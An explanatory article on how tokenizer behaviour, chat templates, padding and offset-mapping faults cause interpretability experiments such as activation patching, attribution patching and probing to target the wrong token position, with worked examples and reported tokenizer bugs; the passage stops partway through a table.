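# How tokenization errors distort activation patching, attribution and probing experiments

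## What are tokens, positions and patching, and what is a misaddressed token?

Interpretability research studies how a neural network arrives at its output by reading or changing the intermediate numbers it computes. A language model computes these numbers separately for each token. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, that the model receives as a single number called its token ID. To run an experiment on a particular word, the researcher must find the word's tokens and give the code their positions, which are their indices in the sequence, counted from 0. Tokenizers, chat formats and batching can all shift a word from the position the researcher expects. The experiment still runs and returns a number, but the result is for a different part of the text.

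### From text to tokens

The standard way of splitting text is byte-pair encoding. A University of Washington lecture credits Sennrich, Haddow and Birch with introducing it in 2016 and OpenAI's GPT-2 with making it popular in 2019. The method starts with each letter as its own token, then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token and adds it to the vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* gives an example corpus in which "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5. The most frequent pair is "u" and "g", with 20 occurrences, so "ug" is added first, followed by "un", with 16, and "hug", with 15. To split a new text, the tokenizer cuts it into words, cuts the words into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them.

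After those three merges, "hug" is one token and "pug" is two ("p" and "ug"). Replacing "hug" with "pug" in a sentence therefore shifts every later token one position to the right.

GPT-2's tokenizer includes the space before a word in the word's token, and Hugging Face's tools display that space as Ġ. mikexcohen's *LLM breakdown 1/6* shows that GPT-2 has a single token for "banana" with a space before it but splits "banana" without the space into several. So a word can take up more positions at the start of a text than in the middle of a sentence.

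The vocabulary also includes special tokens, which represent structure rather than ordinary text, such as the end of a document, the start of a speaker's turn, or padding. For many models, the input should have a special token called the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at position 0.

### What a position holds

Each token ID selects a vector from a table. The layers of the model then update that vector, and interpretability researchers call the running result the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Write $x_i^l$ for the vector at position $i$ on entering layer $l$. Leaving out normalization, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, do in their survey of interpretability methods, one layer computes

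$$m_i = x_i^l + \mathrm{Attention}(x_0^l, \dots, x_i^l), \qquad x_i^{l+1} = m_i + \mathrm{FFN}(m_i).$$

The feed-forward network (FFN) works on one position at a time. Only attention moves information between positions, and in the usual text-generating models it moves information only forwards, so the vector at position $i$ can depend only on tokens 0 to $i$. For example, the vector at "Eiffel" cannot depend on "Tower".

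For a text of $T$ tokens, the residual stream at each layer is a table of $T$ rows, each with the same width (768 in GPT-2 Small). Each row corresponds to one token, but its contents change from layer to layer as attention copies in information from earlier tokens. A fact about a name may be in the name's row at layer 3 and in the last word's row at layer 10.

### Four measurements that need a position

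Activation patching tests whether a piece of internal state affects the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the procedure: choose two similar prompts, run the model on one and save its activations, then run it on the other while overwriting chosen activations with the saved ones. The saved activations come from the source run, and they go into the target run. Let $a$ be the target run's own activation at some layer and position, $a'$ the source run's activation, and $M$ a score computed from the model's output. The patching effect is

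$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a).$$

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) use "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the source and "The Colosseum is in" as the target. If the patched run answers "Paris", the patched activation matters for the answer. They build such pairs by swapping the key tokens for an equal number of other tokens, so the rest of the tokens have the same positions in both prompts.

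*Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, the guide to a widely used interpretability library, gives a fully coded example. Both prompts begin "After John and Mary went to the store". The source continues "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", and the target continues "John gave a bottle of milk to". The score is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary", where a logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token. Without patching, the score is 4.276 for the source and −2.738 for the target. The notebook patches every position at every layer and rescales each result so that 0 means no change from the target run and 1 means full recovery of the source run's value. A patched difference of 0.769 would count as 0.5. In the early layers, patching matters only at the repeated name, the one token that differs between the prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, attention moves the information to the final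 token, and after that patching matters at that position.

Every one of those cells costs a run of the model. Attribution patching replaces the runs with an estimate. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, takes the gradient of the score with respect to each activation in the target run and multiplies it by the difference between the runs:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a.$$

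If the two activations differ by 2 in a single coordinate and the gradient there is 0.3, the estimate is 0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all activations. Nanda estimates that, for patching each attention head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, this is about 30,000 times more efficient than running each patch separately.

Nanda found the attribution patching estimate decent for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, but poor for a whole residual-stream vector. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, expand the error as $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ plus a smaller remainder, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. They trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. In GPT-2, four components account for 80% of the error, according to *Correcting Attribution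 Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026).

Input attribution gives each token of the prompt a score for its contribution to an output. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the answer "Paris", we would expect high scores on the tokens of "Eiffel Tower". A simple version multiplies each token's embedding by the gradient of the output with respect to that embedding. A more careful method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline to the real input, and its scores add up to the difference in output between the two. Both methods score individual tokens, so a name that the tokenizer splits into four tokens gets four scores, and the researcher has to decide how to combine them.

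A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from the model's activations. It might take the vector at the last token of a sentence and predict whether the sentence is true. The usual form is $\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(Wz)$, where $z$ is the vector at a chosen position or an average over several, and training fits only $W$. A successful probe shows that the property is recoverable from $z$, but not that the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues count the choice of token position among the design decisions that can affect the result.

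### From a message to an index

An experiment on a chat model starts with a list of messages, each with a role, such as user or assistant, and some content. A chat template turns the list into one string, the rendered prompt, and adds markers for the roles. It may also add a generation prompt, which marks where the assistant's answer should begin. The tokenizer then converts the string to token IDs. Depending on a setting, it may put a BOS token in front, and Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns that this can duplicate one the template already added. To process several prompts together, the code pads the shorter ones on the left or right to a common length. An attention mask, which TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utilities.tokenize_utils module* computes from the padding, keeps the model from attending to it.

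The index comes last. The researcher may have found it by counting by hand, searching the tokens for a word, or using an offset mapping, which is the tokenizer's list of the characters each token covers. An index is valid only for the sequence it came from.

The tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* investigates where GPT-2 stores a surname by comparing the sentence "Her name was Alex Hart." with a version in which the surname is Carroll. Suppose the tokenizer splits the first sentence into six tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop, and a chat template opens the user's turn with three more tokens: a marker, the word "user" and a line break.

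| Sequence given to the model | Tokens before "Her" | Position of "Hart" | Token at position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence alone | 0 | 4 | the full stop |
| With a BOS token | 1 | 5 | "Hart" |
| In the chat template | 3 | 7 | "was" |
| In the chat template, with two padding tokens on the left | 5 | 9 | "Her" |

Position 5 is correct in only one row. A researcher who finds that position on the plain model and reuses it on the chat version will study the word "was" instead of the intended token.

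### The wrong token, and the right token without the information

A misaddressed token is a token that an experiment reads or changes when the researcher meant a different one. The word "was" in the third row of the table is an example. Reusing an index across examples can also cause this error, even with a single template and no padding. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that the same position can have different meanings across a dataset, for instance when the subject is "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another. Position 2 is the verb in "The war lasted" but part of the subject in "The Black Plague lasted".

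In the prompts about John and Mary, the second name is at position 10 when there is a BOS token in front. Code that counts without the BOS token patches position 9 instead, which is the comma. The two prompts are identical up to and including the comma, and no vector there can depend on later tokens. The source and target runs therefore hold the same vector at position 9 in every layer, so $\delta$ is zero and the patch changes nothing. The experiment then measures an effect of exactly zero at every layer for the one name that decides the answer. This is a constructed example that nobody has reported as a finding, but the same result follows for any patch that lands before the first difference between two prompts. Comparing the result with attribution patching would not reveal the error, because attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the same zero $\delta$ and also gives zero.

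An experiment can also go wrong when the index points to the intended token but the information is not there. For example, patching the second name at layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, at its correct position of 10, will have only a small effect because attention has already moved the information to the end of the prompt. Here the researcher has made a wrong assumption about the model, and the remedy is to measure more layers and positions rather than change the indexing code.

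With words of several tokens the two faults are easy to confuse. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how language models process drug names, patched activations between prompts with real and invented names. For the medical model Meditron3, it reports the largest effect in any layer for each kind of token:

| Patched token | Largest effect |
|---|---|
| First token of the drug name | 0.004 |
| Second-to-last token of the name | 0.086 |
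| Last token of the name | 0.176 |
| First token after the name | 0.011 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.273 |

The effect halves one position to the left of the name's last token and falls to about a seventeenth one position to the right. These measurements are sound, and they show how much an error of one position could change a result. The 0.004 in the first row is ambiguous, because a researcher would get it either from a bug that selects the name's first token instead of its last, or from choosing the first token on purpose in the belief that it stands for the whole name. Where a split word's meaning ends up in the model is an empirical question, and *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) also uses patching to study it.

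Neither fault raises an error, because the vector for a comma or a padding token has the same shape as the vector for a name. The software stores the residual stream at a layer as a tensor, an array whose three axes here are prompt, position and vector component. TransformerLens' patching code copies the slice `[:, position, :]` from one run into the other, and nothing in the array records which word the researcher meant to patch. The library accepts any replacement function "so long as it returns a tensor of the correct shape".

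Some mistakes stop the program. An index beyond the end of the sequence raises an error, and so does subtracting the activations of two prompts of different lengths, unless they have been padded to the same length. The same TransformerLens notebook looks up its answer words, "John" and "Mary", with a function that raises an error if either is more than one token. The position argument a few lines later has no similar check and accepts any integer in range.

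## Which token of a split word carries the word's meaning?

When a tokenizer splits a word, an index that is off by one can still fall inside the intended word. The effect of that error depends on where, and at which layer, the model combines the pieces into a representation of the whole word. In the models researchers have tested, this process, called detokenization, mostly happens at the position of the word's final token, over the first few layers. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) credits the term to Elhage and colleagues, who in 2022 found neurons that respond to "Libertarian", a word their tokenizer splits into "Libert" and "arian".

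### Early evidence for the last token

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied how GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, recalls facts. They ran it on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved the activations, then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single saved vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. They also found a strong effect at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, which did not surprise them, but the effect at the subject's last token was a new discovery.

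The last token of "The Space Needle" is only "le". But each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so "le" is the first position at which the model has received the whole name. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that at "Space", the text could still continue as "Space Jam" or "Space Station".

Feucht and colleagues then trained probes on two Llama models to identify the current token and its neighbours from the vector at a single token. At the last token of a split word or a name, the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens drops sharply in the early layers. This drop does not occur at earlier tokens of a name, such as "Star" in "Star Wars". Feucht and colleagues call the drop token erasure, and suggest that the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole. A model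 might need to do this because the pieces can be unrelated to the word's meaning. In their example, Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. Because of erasure, decoding a token's identity from a middle layer may fail even at the correct position, so researchers cannot use it to check that they have the right token position.

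Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested more directly whether the last token's vector represents the word. They inserted the vector into a new prompt, an instruction to repeat a word twice, and checked whether the model wrote the original word in full. It did so for 64% of split words when the vectors came from layers 5 to 7 of Llama 2 7B. For 22.6% of split words, no layer's vector produced the word.

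In another test, they trained a classifier to distinguish real words from shuffled pieces of words. It reached 89% accuracy from the last token but only 61% from the one before it. Guessing would give 50%. Reading one token too far to the left therefore loses most of the signal, much as the same error halved the patching effect for drug names in the previous section.

### How the pieces combine

These experiments show where the assembled word is, but not which parts of the model assemble it. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter look for those parts using words that Llama 2 7B's tokenizer keeps as one token. They split each word artificially, feed the pieces to the model, and measure canonicity, the cosine similarity at layer 30 of 32 between the vector at the last piece and the vector the model computes for the intact token. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 1 is the second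 layer.

The model's predictions after the word "advanced" depend on how the word is split. When the split is "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts almost the same next words as it does from the intact token, such as "technology". When the split is "advance" and "d", which an English speaker would choose, it predicts "raft" and "iet", treating the "d" as the start of a new word, "draft" or "diet". The fifth of splits with the highest canonicity give the same top prediction as the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the fifth with the lowest.

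Busigin and Pinter then built pairs of split words that have one piece in common, where one split has high canonicity and the other low:

- **Same last piece:** "po" + "or" works well (0.91) and "err" + "or" badly (0.48). The final token is identical, so any difference at its position must come through attention from the piece before it.
- **Same first piece:** "fo" + "lder" works well (0.94) and "fo" + "od" badly (0.51). Attention has the same first piece to read from, so the difference must come mainly from how the model processes the last piece.

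They patched activations from the successful split into the failed one, always at the last piece. Let $s$ be the similarity between the resulting vector and the intact version of the source word, for example "poor". The score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{target}}}{s_{\text{source}} - s_{\text{target}}}$$

When the first pieces differ, patching layer 1's attention output closes 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component at any layer. In one set of measurements, this patch raised $s$ from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 for the successful split. When the last pieces differ, the same patch closes only 1% of the gap, while patching the output of layer 1's feed-forward network (MLP) closes 53%. So attention brings information about the first piece to the last position, and the feed-forward network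 combines it with the last piece.

Layer 1 also attends to the preceding token in ordinary text, so the effect might not have been specific to split words. To test this, Busigin and Pinter applied the same patch to 1,000 two-word sequences, with pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". No single token represents "the cat", so they measured similarity to the source run's final vector instead. The patch closed 6.2% of the gap for word pairs and 50.8% for split words. In another control, an activation from an unrelated split word closed only 8%. Together, these results are good evidence that the patch transfers something specific to the word.

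### How many layers it takes

The more pieces a word is split into, the later the layer at which patching its last piece becomes effective. In Llama 2 7B, patching the residual stream there first closes 80% of the gap at layer 2 for words in two pieces, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six. The middle pieces pass information to the last one. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the activations at all the middle pieces with those from the failed split, canonicity at the last piece fell by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words.

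They repeated the work on twelve models from eight families and found both steps in every one. The number of layers depends on how the model encodes position. Rotary encoding makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. ALiBi lowers attention scores as the distance grows. Learned absolute encoding gives each position its own trained vector, and models that use it need the most layers. The last three columns give the first layer at which the patch closes 80% of the gap:

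| Model | Position encoding | Layers in model | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | learned absolute | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned absolute | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

GPT-2 is a common choice for interpretability tutorials, but it is among the models that take more layers to combine the tokens of a split word. A patch at layer 5 would capture most of a two-token word's meaning in Llama 2 but is too early in GPT-2 XL.

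Position encoding may not explain all of the timing. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split whole questions into single characters and looked for the original tokens in the model's activations. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.2 3B both use rotary encoding, but Gemma recovers most of the original tokens in early layers, while Llama recovers some early and many more in its middle and late layers. Blocking early-layer attention between characters of the same token reduced both recovery and accuracy on the questions.

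Busigin and Pinter also found that vectors from an early layer can be used to predict whether a split will work. They averaged the last-piece vectors of the best fifth of splits and of the worst fifth, then scored other splits along the direction between the two averages. In Llama 2 7B at layer 2, the scores have an AUROC of 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in sentences. AUROC is the probability that a random successful split scores higher than a random failed one, so 0.5 is chance. Across the twelve models, AUROC ranges from 0.76 to 0.94 for words on their own and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. These figures exclude the middle three fifths of splits, which are presumably the hardest to classify, so accuracy on all words would be lower.

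### What an index error costs at each layer

The same pairs show what happens when a patch lands on the wrong piece. Suppose a researcher patches the whole residual stream at one position in Llama 2 7B, and the split word is the end of the prompt. The table shows how much of the gap the patch closes:

| Source and target | Piece patched | At the input to layer 0 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
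| "po" + "or" into "err" + "or" | first | 100% | little |
| "po" + "or" into "err" + "or" | last | 0% | at least 80% |
| "fo" + "lder" into "fo" + "od" | first | 0% | 0% |
| "fo" + "lder" into "fo" + "od" | last | 100% | 100% |

The 0% and 100% entries follow from the model's design, while the other two were measured. Before the first layer, each position holds only its own token, and an earlier piece cannot receive information from a later one.

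A researcher who selects "fo" instead of the last piece measures an effect of exactly zero at every layer and might conclude that the word has no influence on the output. With "poor" and "error", the wrong index is more misleading. At the input, the first piece has the full effect and the last piece has none, so a sweep over layers at the first piece shows an effect that starts large and fades. A researcher could mistake that curve for a finding about the word, but it shows only that attention has finished moving information out of the first piece.

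The last piece also stops mattering once attention has copied its information to later tokens. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) compares patching the token of an entity, such as the subject of a factual prompt, with patching the prompt's final token. At the entity's token, the patch transfers the entity in 90–100% of cases in early and middle layers, but in only 2–4% of cases in late layers. At the final token, the rate rises from about 2.4% to 88–97%. So for a word in the middle of a prompt, the last piece is the right place to patch only in the layers after the model has assembled the word and before attention has moved the information on.

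### Rare words and other languages

Busigin and Pinter's method needs an intact token for comparison, so it cannot test words that the tokenizer always splits. These include most rare words, technical terms and unusual names, for which the choice of piece matters most. Busigin and Pinter tested only English words. Canonicity also counts a split as a failure even if the model's representation of the word is usable but different from the intact token's.

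Evidence on names suggests that the last token's vector often holds only part of the name. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) left the language models unchanged and trained only one extra input vector per layer, which prompts the model to write out a name from its last token's vector. From this vector alone, the best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. With the original text also available, they reproduced 93%. A name's frequency mattered more than its number of tokens. For a rare name, then, part of the information stays at the earlier tokens, and patching only the last token may transfer only part of the name. Averaging the vectors of all the name's tokens made names easier to recover, but made facts about what they refer to, such as a landmark's country, harder to recover.

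*Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of repetition prompt as Kaplan and colleagues to other languages and found that models assemble words step by step. When "Layla" is split into "L", "ay" and "la", the beginning "Lay" can be read from the second piece's vector in the first layer, and the full name from the last piece's vector in the fifth. The pattern appears in several languages, including Gujarati. The paper's method of building new word embeddings from these vectors works poorly for languages that the model does not officially support. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues suggest this is probably because the model's activations are weaker for those languages.

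A question on TransformerLens' issue tracker shows how hard it can be to choose a position. In *Strategy for High-Fragmentation Tokenization (Yoruba) in HookedTransformer?*, saaga23 was preparing an experiment on Yoruba, a West African language, with GPT-2 Medium. The tokenizer splits the word "Atọwọda" into nine tokens: "At", three for the first "ọ", "w", three for the second "ọ", and "da". The letter "ọ" is stored as three bytes, and GPT-2's tokenizer gives each one its own token, so six of the nine positions hold only part of a letter. The user asked whether to average over the pieces or ignore the bytes as noise.

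Ignoring the byte tokens in a patching experiment would be a mistake, because they spell two of the word's letters. The findings on English suggest trying "da", the first position with access to the whole word. But the longest words Busigin and Pinter tested had six pieces, and GPT-2 may never combine the pieces of this one. This case illustrates a plausible risk rather than a tool fault or a false finding, because the tokenizer worked as designed and the user reported no patching results.

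Newer tokenizers split Yoruba much less. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) measured an average of 2.26 tokens per word for Yoruba with GPT-5's tokenizer, against 1.22 for English. The average for Amharic, which has its own script, is 8.97. The tokenizers of open models, which interpretability researchers can patch, split Amharic less. Llama 4's uses about 3 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English, and Gemma 4's uses 2.5 times as many.

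## How is a stretch of text matched to token positions, and how does the match fail?

To patch the last piece of a word, a researcher has to find that piece's position. Experiments are usually about text, such as a name in a prompt or a wrong number in an answer, but activations are indexed by token. Most code finds where the word begins and ends in the string, then looks for the tokens that cover those characters. Either step can return the wrong position without raising an error.

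### Offsets and the two selection rules

The second step relies on the offset mapping, which records the stretch of text that each token came from. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* describes this tracking as a key feature of the company's "fast" tokenizers. Token $i$ gets a pair $(s_i, e_i)$, where $s_i$ is the index of its first character, counted from 0, and $e_i$ is the index just after its last.

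In the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the letters of "brown" are characters 10 to 14, so the span is (10, 15). Llama 3's tokenizer has one token for each of these words, and every token except the first includes the space before its word. The correct offsets are therefore (9, 15) for " brown" and (15, 19) for " fox".

Given a span $(a, b)$, code usually selects tokens by one of two rules:

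- **Containment:** the token lies entirely inside the span, so $a \le s_i$ and $e_i \le b$.
- **Overlap:** the token shares at least one character with the span, so $s_i < b$ and $a < e_i$.

Overlap finds the token for "brown", but containment, seemingly the more cautious choice, finds nothing because the token starts one character before the word. For "brown fox", containment returns only " fox", which is harder to notice than an empty result. If a word in mid-sentence is split into several tokens, containment drops the first and keeps the rest. This doesn't affect an experiment on the last token, but it changes an average over the whole word.

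Some tokenizers leave the leading space out of their offsets and others include it, so code can work on one model and fail on another. In a forum thread, *Qwen tokenizer, omit Ġ from offset_mapping*, a user compares two tokenizers on "A girl is styling her hair." The offsets for "girl" are (1, 6) with a Qwen3 tokenizer and (2, 6) with BERT's. Containment finds the word with BERT's offsets but not with Qwen3's. One reply suggests adding 1 to the start of every token that begins with a space. The original poster points out that this is unreliable for text with several spaces in a row, where some tokens consist only of spaces.

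Hugging Face's developers also ran into this difference. Their code for grouping tokens into words now looks for a space both in the character before a token and in the token's first character, according to SemanticDiff's *Update pipeline word heuristic to work with whitespace in token offsets*. Both conventions are valid, but code that assumes one can fail when the tokenizer uses the other.

### The Llama 3 offset fault

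In 2024, Hugging Face's tokenizers library returned wrong offsets for Llama 3. Aflt98 reported the error in *tokenizer offset_mapping is incorrect* after running the sentence about the fox through the Llama 3.1 8B Instruct tokenizer. Each token's start was right, but its end was the same number, as in (0, 0) for "The", (3, 3) for " quick" and (9, 9) for " brown", so the token appeared to cover no characters. When Aflt98 used the offsets to cut the tokens out of the text, they got ten empty strings.

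The two rules respond differently to these offsets. The table applies both formulas to four spans.

| Span | Containment, correct offsets | Overlap, correct offsets | Containment, faulty offsets | Overlap, faulty offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" (0, 3) | BOS, "The" | "The" | BOS, "The", " quick" | nothing |
| "brown" (10, 15) | nothing | " brown" | " fox" | nothing |
| "brown fox" (10, 19) | " fox" | " brown", " fox" | " fox", " jumps" | " fox" |
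| "dog" (40, 43) | nothing | " dog" | nothing | nothing |

For "brown", containment returns " fox", because that token's faulty offsets, (15, 15), fall on the span's right edge and satisfy both conditions. It likewise returns the next word for every word from "quick" to "lazy". The first row also shows a smaller problem that occurs even with correct offsets. The BOS token doesn't come from the text and has offsets (0, 0), so containment includes it in any span that starts at the first character.

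Suppose a researcher patches between this sentence and a version that replaces "brown" with "red", and the code selects " fox" in both. At the input to layer 0, the two runs have the same vector at " fox", so the patch has no effect. In later layers, attention can move colour information to " fox", and the effect may grow. The researcher might conclude that the model takes several layers to process the adjective, when the results only show information arriving at the next word.

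Overlap returns no tokens for single words, which is safer, but an empty result does not always stop the program. Code that reads the last selected token raises an error, while code that loops over the selected tokens to patch them changes nothing and reports an effect of zero. For "brown fox", overlap returns one of the two tokens, so a check for an empty list would not catch the fault.

The fault affected only some tokens. In the forum post *BUGs on offset-mapping*, a user tokenized a text that begins "Suppose A represents a certain relation". Llama 3 splits "Suppose" into two tokens with correct offsets, (0, 3) and (3, 7). All the later words are single tokens, and their offsets have equal start and end. A researcher who tested the mapping on a split word would therefore have seen correct offsets. The faulty offsets were on single-token words, which researchers often choose for patching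 because they keep two prompts aligned. Even for "Suppose", containment would select " A" as the last token instead of "pose", because " A" comes next and its offsets, (7, 7), count as inside the span.

This pattern suggests a fault in how the tokenizer handles `ignore_merges`, an option listed in Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation*. The option makes the tokenizer look for a piece of text in the vocabulary before it applies any merges. If it finds " brown" there, it can skip building the token from smaller ones. In the repaired source code, on Docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.22.2*, a token found by this shortcut gets offsets from 0 to the length of the piece. The faulty output is what one would expect if the shortcut had recorded a length of zero.

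Users reported the problem in mid-2024. Ecosyste.ms' *huggingface/tokenizers issues and pull requests* lists issue 1517 and, about a month later, issue 1553, "Llama-3 offset-mapping needs fixing". On the model's own page, justshao showed the same behaviour with the text "Sample input" in *Unexpected Results from Tokenizer*. The developers fixed the problem, which is described in the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of tokenizers* as the "most awaited offset issue with Llama", in version 0.20.1. It was released before 5 November 2024, the date Rust Digger's *tokenizers* gives for version 0.20.3. A project that still uses the faulty version, for instance to reproduce an old result, gets the wrong offsets.

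This is a demonstrated tool fault, but none of the users who reported it described a research finding that depended on it. They had noticed odd offsets or empty strings. The fault may also have affected other functions. In *apply_chat_template method not working correctly for llama 3 tokenizer*, a user traced faulty masks over the assistant's turns to the function that looks up a token by character.

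While the issue was open, Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, published a replacement tokenizer class that calculates each token's end as its start plus the length of its stored string. This is reliable for plain English. For " brown", it gives 9 + 6 = 15, which is correct. But it is unreliable for Chinese, because the stored string has one symbol per byte and many characters take more than one byte. A token for two Chinese characters, at three bytes each, would have a stored length of 6 and an end four characters too far to the right. Under the overlap rule, that token could then match words that come after it.

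Version 0.20.0 also added a faster way to encode text without computing offsets. The offsets it returns "will be all zeros", according to its documentation in *Perf improvement 16% by removing offsets*. An overlap test then selects no tokens, while a containment test selects every token if the span starts at character 0.

### Text that is already split into words

Datasets for tasks such as part-of-speech tagging often come as lists of words. When the tokenizer is given such a list, the offsets count from the start of each word rather than the start of the text. With BERT's tokenizer, the first token of every word has a start offset of 0, so code can use a 0 to find where each word begins.

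This fails for RoBERTa-type tokenizers when they add a space in front of each word. In the thread *Issues with offset_mapping values*, one user gave a RoBERTa tokenizer the word "drieme" twice, and it split both copies into "d" and "rieme". The first "d" had offsets (0, 1), but the second had (1, 1). Another user tried six words and got (0, 5) for the first, "hello", but (1, 5) for the second, "world". From the second word on, the start offset counts the added space but the end offset doesn't. Code that looks for a start offset of 0 would find only the first of the six words, and cutting "world" at its offsets gives "orld".

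The first person to reply called this a bug, so it is also a demonstrated tool fault. One workaround in the thread is to ignore the offsets and look for tokens that begin with the space symbol Ġ. The other is to join the words with spaces and tokenize the result as ordinary text, which gave the correct offsets (6, 11) for "world".

### Several tokens inside one character

Byte-level tokenizers can split a single character into several tokens. In the same thread, the RoBERTa tokenizer split "üù" into four tokens, two for each letter. When the words were joined by spaces, the tokens' offsets were (32, 33), (32, 33), (33, 34) and (33, 34). These offsets are correct because both tokens of each letter come from the same character, but they violate the assumption that different tokens have different offsets.

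GPT-2 splits the Yoruba word "Atọwọda", for example, into nine tokens. For the word on its own, the correct offsets would be (0, 2), then (2, 3) three times, (3, 4), (4, 5) three times, and (5, 7). A program that stores token positions in a dictionary keyed by offset would keep only five of the nine tokens. A program that takes the first token covering a given character would get only the first byte of "ọ".

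Offsets can also count bytes instead of characters. The tokenizers library computes them in bytes and converts them to characters on request. In "Atọwọda", the final "da" is at (5, 7) in characters but (9, 11) in bytes, because each "ọ" adds two bytes. If a researcher treats byte offsets as character offsets in a long prompt, each accented letter increases the error for all later words. A test on plain English doesn't reveal the problem. Version 0.8.0 of the library fixed wrong offsets that occurred when a character was split into several bytes, according to the change log reproduced by Rust Digger.

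### Finding the right words in the string

Even a correct offset mapping gives the wrong token if the text search, which normally returns the first match, finds the wrong characters. In the first section's source prompt about John and Mary, a search for "Mary" finds the first mention, at position 4, but the experiment is about the second, at position 10. Patching position 4 in both prompts has exactly zero effect, as patching the comma did.

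The result is more misleading if the code searches each prompt for the name that prompt repeats. In the target prompt, where John gives the bottle, a search for "John" finds position 2. The code then copies the vector of the first "Mary" over the vector of the first "John". This probably changes the output, but the change does not measure the effect of the repetition. Short words can also match inside longer ones, as "art" does in "Hart".

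A search can also fail without raising an error. Python's usual search function returns −1 when it finds nothing. If the researcher searches the fox sentence for "Brown" with a capital letter and calculates the end of the span as the start plus five, the span is (−1, 4), and overlap selects the BOS token, "The" and " quick".

Two strings can look the same on screen and still not match, because Unicode, the standard for encoding characters, allows "ï" to be either one character or an "i" followed by a combining mark. Many tokenizers convert such variants to a single form before splitting the text. According to *Delta Tokenizer* (Zhang and Cao, 2026), a paper on faster tokenization, the tokenizer first recognizes special tokens, then may rewrite characters, then cuts the text into pieces and applies the merges. The offsets should still refer to the original string. According to *Tokenizers*,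 the library's package page on PyPI, it is "always possible" to recover the part of the original that corresponds to a token. But the offsets have sometimes been wrong, as in *Fast tokenizers calculate wrong offsets when special characters are present*, Lightrun's copy of a bug report about BERT's tokenizer and a sentence containing "naïve" and a mask token.

The offsets are thus valid only in the original string. A researcher may instead search a string decoded from the token IDs. For Llama 3, decoding with special tokens included puts the 17-character BOS marker in front, so "brown" is at (27, 32) in the decoded sentence about the fox. That span selects " over" and " the" when it is applied to the offsets of the original sentence. Adding text after tokenizing can also make a mapping obsolete, because the tokens may change. Zhang and Cao give the example of adding "line" to a text that ends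 in "pipe".

These search errors are plausible given how the functions work, but the examples are constructed, and no one has reported such errors as causes of a published result.

### When a word boundary falls inside a token

Sometimes no selection rule can give the right answer, because one token covers the end of one word and the start of the next. This is rare in English because tokenizers usually split text at spaces before they learn any merges, so no token contains parts of two words separated by a space. It is more of a risk in Chinese, which has no spaces between words, in German, which joins words into compounds, and in code, where programmers often write several punctuation marks in a row.

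Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, measured how often this happens. For Chinese and German, they used standard programs to find the boundaries between words, or between the parts of a compound, in 1,000 Wikipedia entries per language. For code, they counted the end of every punctuation mark as a boundary in 200 snippets from each of six programming languages. The table gives the percentage of boundaries that fall inside a token, for six of the seven tokenizers they tested and one of the programming languages.

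| Tokenizer | Chinese | German | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 14.1 | 3.4 | 25.1 |
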